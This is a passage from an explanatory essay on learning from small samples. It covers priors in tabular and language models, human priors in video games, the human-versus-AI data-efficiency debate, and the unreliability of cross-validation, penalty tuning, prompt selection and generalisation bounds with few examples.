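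Credit data provides less direct evidence of a mismatch. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers by risk more accurately on average than any of the other 32 methods, but it predicted too few defaults in all 14 data sets. The shortfall averaged 1.42 percentage points, compared with an average default rate of about 22%. If the direction of the error were a coin flip for each data set, all 14 would agree only about once in 8,000 tries. TabICLv2 predicted too few defaults in 13 of the 14, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. This bias doesn't matter if a bank only ranks applicants, but a bank that used the predictions to set money aside for expected losses would set aside too little unless it corrected them.

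The paper does not identify the cause. A wrong prior about default rates is one possible cause, but it cannot easily explain the whole pattern, because several of the data sets contain more than 100,000 loans. That much data would outweigh almost any prior if the network followed Bayes' rule exactly. Part of the cause may therefore lie in how the network approximates that rule, or in the processing around it.

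On the same benchmark, Mitra, another network trained on invented tables, did worst of 27 methods at predicting how much lenders lost on defaulted loans. It explained 16.6% of the variation, while TabPFN-3 explained 53.7%. Lenders often recover either nearly everything or nearly nothing, and Mitra's tables may have prepared it badly for this unusual distribution. But TabPFN-3 also learned from invented tables, so the problem is not invented data in general. According to the paper, such networks differ in too many ways for a comparison of finished systems to isolate the effect of the prior. It lists features of a loan portfolio that could cause a mismatch with the prior, including the lender's own policies, changes in the economy and the absence of rejected applicants from the records.

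A user's examples can also contradict what a language model learned from its training text, and for a Bayesian learner, a few consistent examples can overturn even a very strong prior. Suppose a user reverses the labels on product reviews, so that "positive" marks the bad ones. The learner might start by giving this reversed meaning odds of one in a million, and might expect 95% of labels to be correct under either meaning. Each reversed example multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19. After four examples the odds are about 1 to 8, and after five they are about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the reversed meaning.

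Random labels have a different effect because about half of them fit each meaning, so the evidence roughly cancels out and the prior dominates. This would explain why Min and colleagues found that random labels barely reduced accuracy. Their result does not show that a model would also ignore consistently wrong labels. It is also weak evidence about current models, since it comes from models of 2022 or earlier.

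### People without their usual cues

People also rely on priors when they learn something new. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much by changing the appearance of a simple computer game. Players had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies and spikes, but nobody told them this. The versions below all had the same layout, rules and shortest route, and a different group of 120 people played each one.

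| Change to the game's appearance | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures replace the objects | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All object cues removed together | 20 | 40 |

In the misleading version, coins and ice creams stood for dangers, while spikes and enemies stood for the door and key. Players took longer with this version than with plain blocks, so a wrong prior was worse than a missing one. General assumptions mattered more than specific ones. Not knowing what each object was slowed players less than being unable to tell where the objects were or to assume that similar things behave alike.

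To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a learning program that started with no knowledge of games. The program needed about 4 million inputs for the original version and did no worse on most of the altered ones, but it took nearly twice as long on the one in which similar things no longer looked alike. Its network was convolutional, a design with a built-in preference for treating similar-looking things alike.

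The 20-minute figure probably understates the slowdown, because many players gave up on that version, and those who finished were probably more skilled or persistent. Even so, missing cues do not explain the whole difference between people and the program. People made about 3,000 inputs a minute in the smaller game. At that rate, 20 minutes is about 60,000 inputs, still far fewer than the program needed for an easier game. The players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left, and they may also have had a better way of learning. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

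Familiar cues can also hurt performance. In another game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. This ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program with human-like assumptions

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the opposite approach and gave a program assumptions like those of people. Their program, EMPA, assumes that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that they affect each other only on contact, and that objects of the same kind behave alike. It searches for the set of rules that best explains its observations, plans experiments to learn what unfamiliar objects do, and uses the rules to plan how to win.

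With ten kinds of object, EMPA's hypothesis space contains more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. EMPA gives them all equal weight, so its prior knowledge of the rules consists of which games the space excludes. The counting formula uses the logarithm of the number of games, which is about 86. If the space contains a perfect rule, the formula requires about 900 independent examples to give 95% confidence that the error is at most 10%. EMPA's observations are not independent, since it chooses many of them, but people needed a roughly similar number of actions, usually learning a game within 1,000.

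EMPA and 300 people played 90 games in which every object appeared as a plain coloured block. They were scored on both the number of levels completed and the speed. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and it did better than people on about two-thirds of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard neural network method with no such assumptions, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about finding a key while avoiding monsters, people and EMPA finished within 500 steps. DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million.

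The comparison favours EMPA in two ways. It receives a list of objects and their positions, while DDQN works from the screen. EMPA also describes games in a simplified form of the language in which their designers wrote them, so its hypothesis space has almost no approximation error. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the language matches the games less closely. EMPA also needed more than knowledge of possible rules. It failed on many games when the researchers replaced its planned experiments with mostly random exploration.

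The results show that human-like assumptions can make a program about as efficient as people on simple games, but not where people's assumptions come from or whether the same explanation holds for language or driving.

### Do people need less data because they already know more?

This question became a public dispute in 2026. One side argues that people come to a new task already trained. A teenager may learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after 16 years of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Comparing those hours with the training of a network that started from random weights is therefore a poor way to judge which learns better. The game experiments support this view, since people slowed down without their priors and a program sped up when it had similar ones.

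Better algorithms can also close part of the gap. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, learns a model of each game as it plays and uses that model to plan. Its median score on a standard set of Atari games exceeds a human baseline after about two hours of play per game, although it starts with no knowledge of objects or goals. It still does badly on some games that require long exploration before any reward.

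The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that prior training does not explain the gap. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words or word fragments by adulthood, while leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Counting everything a person sees and feels would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions, which is still far less. Patel adds that people who are blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, so the extra sensory data cannot be what matters.

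*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the same gap, makes a similar argument about sensory data. It also considers whether children learn efficiently because they choose what to explore. In theory this could explain the entire gap, but according to the essay, the data children actually choose is unremarkable. The argument from blindness and deafness shows that no one sense is essential, though sensory experience as a whole may still add a lot, because a blind child can hear, touch and move through the world.

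Patel next argues that evolution cannot have passed down anything like the weights of a trained model. If people inherit their training, the genome has to carry it. The genome's roughly 3 billion letters fit in less than a gigabyte at two bits each, while the largest AI models take up terabytes. Only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins.

Inherited knowledge can still be valuable, because a short piece of prior knowledge can save a lot of data. Naming five of the 20 features takes only 14 bits, yet it cut the number of patients the clinic needed from 250 to 85. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning. Both count as prior knowledge in the sense used here, so the genome argument limits the form of what people inherit more than its value.

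*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) tested a version of this idea in artificial neural networks. The study combined a genetic algorithm with ordinary training but did not pass learned weights from one generation to the next. Evolution still made learning faster. The journal's editors called the study useful but its evidence incomplete, so it supports the possibility more strongly than it supports any claim about human brains.

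Size is another possible explanation, since the brain has many more connections than current models have weights, and larger models need less data. Patel answers with the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022. It gives the loss of a model with N weights and D units of training text as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E, A and B are constants, α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28. If a model divides its computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term is β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could reach the same loss with a data term 1 + β/α, or about 1.8, times as large. It would therefore need only 1/8.5 as much text, since 1.8 to the power 1/0.28 is about 8.5. Patel rounds this to a factor of ten, which is far too small to explain the gap. The calculation shows that enlarging models of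 this kind is not enough if the law holds, but it extends the law far beyond the models to which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it.

Patel's strongest evidence is how models learn new skills after pre-training. If people learn quickly only because they already know so much, a model trained on trillions of words should also learn new skills quickly. Instead, Patel writes, AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person can learn a new programming language without hundreds of teachers.

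This is a real difficulty for the view that prior training explains everything, but the evidence comes from how companies train models, not from a controlled comparison. Companies may buy more data than a model needs because they want the model to be reliable for millions of users and can spread the cost over them. Models can also learn some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, with no further training.

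Even if pre-trained models need far more data than people do to learn each new skill, the cause could be a worse prior or a worse way of learning. These causes are hard to separate in robotics. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while the pre-trained model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on ten demonstrations per task still failed most of the time. That model had been trained on many robot movements, but it lacked a person's years of experience handling objects. For a fair test, both learners would have to start with equally useful experience, and nobody knows how to measure the usefulness of a person's experience.

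## How can one tell from so few examples whether the learner is reliable?

Suppose the clinic sets aside ten of its 20 records, chooses a rule with the other ten, and finds that the rule predicts all ten hidden outcomes correctly. A rule with an error rate of p does this with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5% when p is 26%. At 95% confidence, the clinic has therefore ruled out only error rates above 26%. Similar calculations for other results give:

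| Held-out cases | Errors | True error rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | up to 26% |
| 30 | 0 | up to 10% |
| 30 | 3 | 2% to 27% |
| 300 | 30 | 7% to 14% |

The rows with no errors give only an upper limit, and the others give both a lower and an upper limit. All of these limits assume that the test cases are independent draws from the source and that nobody used them to choose the rule. The clinic would need 299 correct predictions in a row to show that the rule's error rate is at most 1%.

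Testing also takes examples away from training. When the gene variant was right for 70% of patients and the other 19 features were coin flips, the gene rule fit best, with no ties, in 31% of samples of 20 patients. Holding out ten of the 20 for testing lowers that to 13%, and the test is still weak.

A rule fixed in advance avoids this problem. If the pharmacologist had named the gene rule before anyone opened the records, the clinic could have tested it on all 20 patients, and 20 correct predictions would have ruled out error rates above 14%.

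### Cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every record for both training and testing. The researcher splits the data into K parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The average score estimates how well the learner will do on new examples. In the leave-one-out version, each part is a single example, so the clinic would train 20 rules on 19 patients each and test each rule on the remaining patient.

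This wastes little training data, but it doesn't create new test cases. Twenty patients still supply only 20 right-or-wrong outcomes. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured how far the estimates stray. He generated data on which a simple classifier was right 75% of the time, estimated its accuracy by cross-validation, and compared the estimate with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. Combining these simulations with results from brain scans, he suggests the following margins, which about 90% of estimates should stay within:

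| Sample size | Margin around the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

With 100 independent test cases, the binomial distribution alone would give an error bar of about ±7 points. The error bar is wider in cross-validation, partly because the classifier varies with the training data. It can be wider still with real data, since several scans of one person are not independent examples. In a public contest to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans, the organisers scored each entry on one test set of 30 people and another of 28, and the two scores could differ by about 15 points.

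Researchers often underestimate these margins because they calculate them from the spread of scores across the K parts. The usual formula assumes those scores are independent, but the classifiers that produced them share most of their training data. In Varoquaux's simulations, the resulting error bars were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted the simulations to a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases and also found that the error bars were often too narrow, even for well-behaved artificial data.

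### Why smaller studies report higher accuracy

Published small studies tend to overestimate accuracy, although chance alone should make them underestimate it about as often. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) reviews 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. Reported accuracy fell as samples grew, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. Varoquaux found the same pattern in reviews covering several brain disorders.

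The depression studies in one of those reviews did not show this pattern, although none of them had a large sample. A model that scores well may also do worse on other groups of patients. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies, chosen largely by citation count. The median accuracy was 95.3%, but only 20 studies had tested a model on people from a different cohort, site or data set. Ten studies allowed a comparison of internal and external performance, and external performance was lower in eight.

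Larger studies may face a harder task because they tend to recruit more varied patients. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, tested chance as an alternative explanation by drawing small samples from one large data set, which held brain scans of 934 people with depression and 934 without. A classifier trained and tested on the full data set was right 61% of the time. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and applied leave-one-out cross-validation to each.

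In samples of 20 people, the estimated accuracy ranged from 10% to 95%, and 13% of samples gave 70% or more. In samples of 100, it ranged from 35% to 81%, and only 2% reached 70%. Differences in recruitment cannot explain this, since every sample came from the same pool. If researchers and journals favour high scores, the small studies that get published will come mostly from the top of a very wide range.

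Flint and colleagues also separated the effects of small training sets from those of small test sets. When they trained on 20 people but tested on 300, accuracy ranged from 32% to 69%. When they trained one classifier on 1,254 people and tested it on different groups of 20, accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%. The misleadingly high scores therefore came from small test sets. Scarce training data did little harm in this study because accuracy stopped improving at about 30 training examples. It would matter more on a task where accuracy keeps improving with more examples.

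Some inflated scores come from mistakes rather than chance. Cross-validation is fair only if the researcher repeats every step that uses the labels within each training set. Vabalas and colleagues generated 50 random features with no relation to the labels, selected the most promising ones using all the data, and then cross-validated a classifier on them. The estimates were well above the true accuracy of 50%, even with 1,000 examples. When they repeated the selection and tuning within each training set, a method called nested cross-validation, the estimates stayed close to 50%. Selecting features on all the data inflated the estimates much more than tuning the classifier on all the data. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a 2026 review, found that studies still frequently selected features before splitting the data.

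### Choosing the prior on the same few examples

The laboratory could calculate how strong its prior should be because it knew how much its readings and drug effects varied. Most researchers don't know how strong a penalty should be, so they estimate it from the training data. This brings back the selection effect, because they are using data too scarce for choosing a rule to also decide how much to rely on those data.

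Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, measured the uncertainty this adds. In one example, they used a model to predict a patient's blood pressure a year ahead from seven measurements. They multiplied the model's fitted coefficients by a shrinkage factor, where 1 means no change and smaller values pull predictions towards the average. They estimated the factor by bootstrapping, drawing many new samples from the original one with replacement and repeating the analysis on each.

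With 262 patients, the estimated factor was 0.94, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With 50 patients, it was 0.78, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.21. The data suggested that the model needed more shrinkage, but the interval was too wide to show whether to halve the coefficients or leave them alone. Moving from one end of the interval to the other changed the prediction by more than 10 mmHg for ten patients in the smaller sample, and by more than 15 mmHg for three of them.

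Riley and colleagues also simulated 500 data sets at each of ten sizes, from 100 to 1,000 people, with 20 predictors, and tested each fitted model on 5,000 new cases. One of their measures was the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. At the smallest sizes, the slope ranged from about 0 to 5 for some penalised methods. Averaging over bootstrap samples made the choice of penalty more stable, but they still conclude that penalties are least reliable when overfitting is worst.

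Penalties still help on average. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* reports simulations based on 128 cancer patients, of whom 25 had the event that the model was meant to predict. Every shrinkage method improved calibration compared with the unpenalised fit. Riley and colleagues agree that penalties help on average, but warn that the penalty chosen for a researcher's single data set may be far too strong or too weak.

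A small test sample gives little help in choosing between settings. Suppose that setting A is right and setting B wrong on 10% of all cases, and the reverse is true on 5%, so A is 5 points more accurate. On 20 test cases, A scores higher 61% of the time, ties 21% of the time and scores lower 18% of the time. If the researcher breaks ties at random, A is chosen 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. With a dozen settings, the odds of picking the best are much lower.

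The same difficulty arises with prompts for language models, where small changes to the wording around the examples can alter accuracy considerably. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that earlier work had reported accuracy "with a few examples" after using many more to choose the prompt or other settings. They asked what happens when only those few examples are available.

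One study tested nine language models on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, with five labelled examples and about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. Choosing a prompt by cross-validation, or by a related method based on data compression, closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most model sizes, the cross-validated prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. In about 27% of cases, the choice lowered accuracy by about 13%. Using up to 40 examples or more computation to choose the prompt did not consistently improve the results.

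Perez and colleagues found much the same for ADAPET, a method that trains a language model on 32 labelled examples. They used those examples to decide how many words to hide during training and when to stop. Across eight tasks, cross-validated settings scored 73.0 on average, randomly chosen ones 73.9 and the best ones 77.2. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the best settings were chosen and scored on the same validation data, but this doesn't affect the comparison between cross-validated and random settings. All these models date from 2021 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ for current ones.

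More tuning can even backfire. *Reply to: Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, an article on predicting traits from brain scans, describes a contest in which cross-validation scores kept improving as researchers worked longer with the data. The highest-scoring models did worse on data the researchers had never seen.

### How tight can a guarantee be with 30 examples?

The clinic could replace the test set with a bound that covers all its rules at once. If it divides a 5% chance of failure equally among the 40 one-feature rules, a rule that fits all 20 patients has an expected risk of at most 28%. That is nearly as good as the 26% from ten held-out patients, and the clinic could use every patient to choose the rule. If the pharmacologist had given the gene rule half the prior weight, its limit would be 17%.

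PAC-Bayes bounds extend this approach to infinite hypothesis spaces. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues examined whether these bounds can give better guarantees than a test set with only 30 to 60 examples. They used artificial problems with a single numerical input and a yes/no label, simple enough to optimise almost everything. For each kind of bound, they trained a neural network on 80,000 problems to turn a data set into a classifier with the lowest possible bound. They then compared the guarantees, at 90% confidence, on 1,024 new problems.

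The best PAC-Bayes bounds used 40% of the examples to set the prior and all of them to choose the final classifier. Their guarantees were slightly tighter than any from the Chernoff test-set bound, a common approximation to the binomial calculation. The tightest guarantee came from the exact binomial bound, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% (18 of 30) withheld for testing. However, the resulting classifier had about twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes classifier trained with the same split.

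Part of the difference comes from the mathematics of the bounds. If a rule makes three errors on 30 test cases, its error rate is at most 24% by the exact binomial calculation, 28% by the Chernoff bound and 32% by Hoeffding's inequality, all at 95% confidence. Foong and colleagues proved that a broad family of PAC-Bayes bounds, including many of the best-known ones, cannot on average be tighter than a certain expression. When the data leave the prior unchanged, that expression becomes the Chernoff bound, so these bounds are then looser on average than the binomial calculation.

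One of the tightest bounds in the family also includes an extra term, ln(2√n)/n, which matters little for large samples. With 30 examples, it raises the upper limit on the error rate from 10% to 16% for a rule that was fixed in advance and makes no errors on those examples. Foong and colleagues left open whether the term is necessary, and whether a different kind of PAC-Bayes bound could match the binomial calculation when the data leave the prior unchanged.

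Foong and colleagues studied problems much simpler than most real ones, and they optimised a bound on 80,000 similar problems, which a user with a single data set could not do. The guarantees also assume independent examples from an unchanging source, which they consider unrealistic for many uses in health care.

### Checks for a small sample

The easiest protection is to fix as many choices as possible before looking at the labels. Varoquaux applied almost 50 standard analysis methods to brain scans whose labels he had altered so that no method should beat 50%. With all 12 scanning sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With four sessions, at least one method reached 71%. A researcher who had chosen one method in advance would have had only one chance of being misled, instead of almost 50. With a pre-trained model, researchers can use the similarity measures that Galan-Cuenca and colleagues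 studied to choose a source before training, instead of comparing many sources on the few labelled examples.

When a search is unavoidable, readers need to know how wide it was. Perez and colleagues recommend reporting every prompt and setting considered, counting validation examples among the "few", and running the final test only once. They also advise against borrowing settings that earlier work tuned on the same benchmark, because those settings carry information from examples the learner isn't supposed to have. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, on diagnosing appendicitis in children, recommends registering studies in advance and publishing complete results, code and data whatever the outcome.

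A permutation test measures how well a search can score by luck. The clinic repeatedly shuffles the outcomes among its 20 patients, reruns its entire search, and records the best score. If its features behave like independent coin flips, the search will find a one-feature rule that is right for at least 15 patients in about 57% of the shuffles, so a rule that gets 15 right with the true outcomes is no evidence that any feature matters. In 2017, Varoquaux's literature search suggested that only about 15% of studies that decode mental states from brain scans used such tests.

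A researcher with only one sample can use the bootstrap to estimate how much the result would vary across other samples. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* describes an early study that rebuilt a model on bootstrap samples and found much wider intervals for each patient's risk than those from the original model alone. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* argues for checking the variation in penalties and accuracy in the same way, even when a sample meets the recommended minimum size. But bootstrap samples contain only the original patients, so they cannot show how the model would perform on kinds of patient the clinic has never recorded. Flint and colleagues suggest publishing the trained model so that other groups can test it on their own patients.

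Every reported accuracy should come with an interval based on the number of independent test cases. The intervals a model gives for its own predictions also need checking, because they depend on its prior. Johnson and colleagues trained a Gaussian process on 40 points from a formula for the buckling of columns. Its typical error was 0.17, compared with 0.42 for TabPFN v2.5, but its 95% intervals were only 0.04 wide on average, far too narrow for errors of that size. TabPFN's intervals averaged 0.66 and rarely missed the true value. These figures are medians over 20 random training sets, and Johnson and colleagues note that a single training set could rank the two methods differently.

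Finally, a researcher can vary the prior and see whether the estimate changes. Suppose the laboratory's readings average 3. The table gives its estimate of the drug's effect under three priors.

| Readings | No prior | Prior variance 1 | Prior variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 3.0 | 2.97 | 2.88 |

The laboratory can report an effect of about 3 from 400 readings, whichever prior its readers prefer. But when it has only four readings, the choice of prior changes the estimate fivefold, so it should report all three estimates and explain why it favours one.
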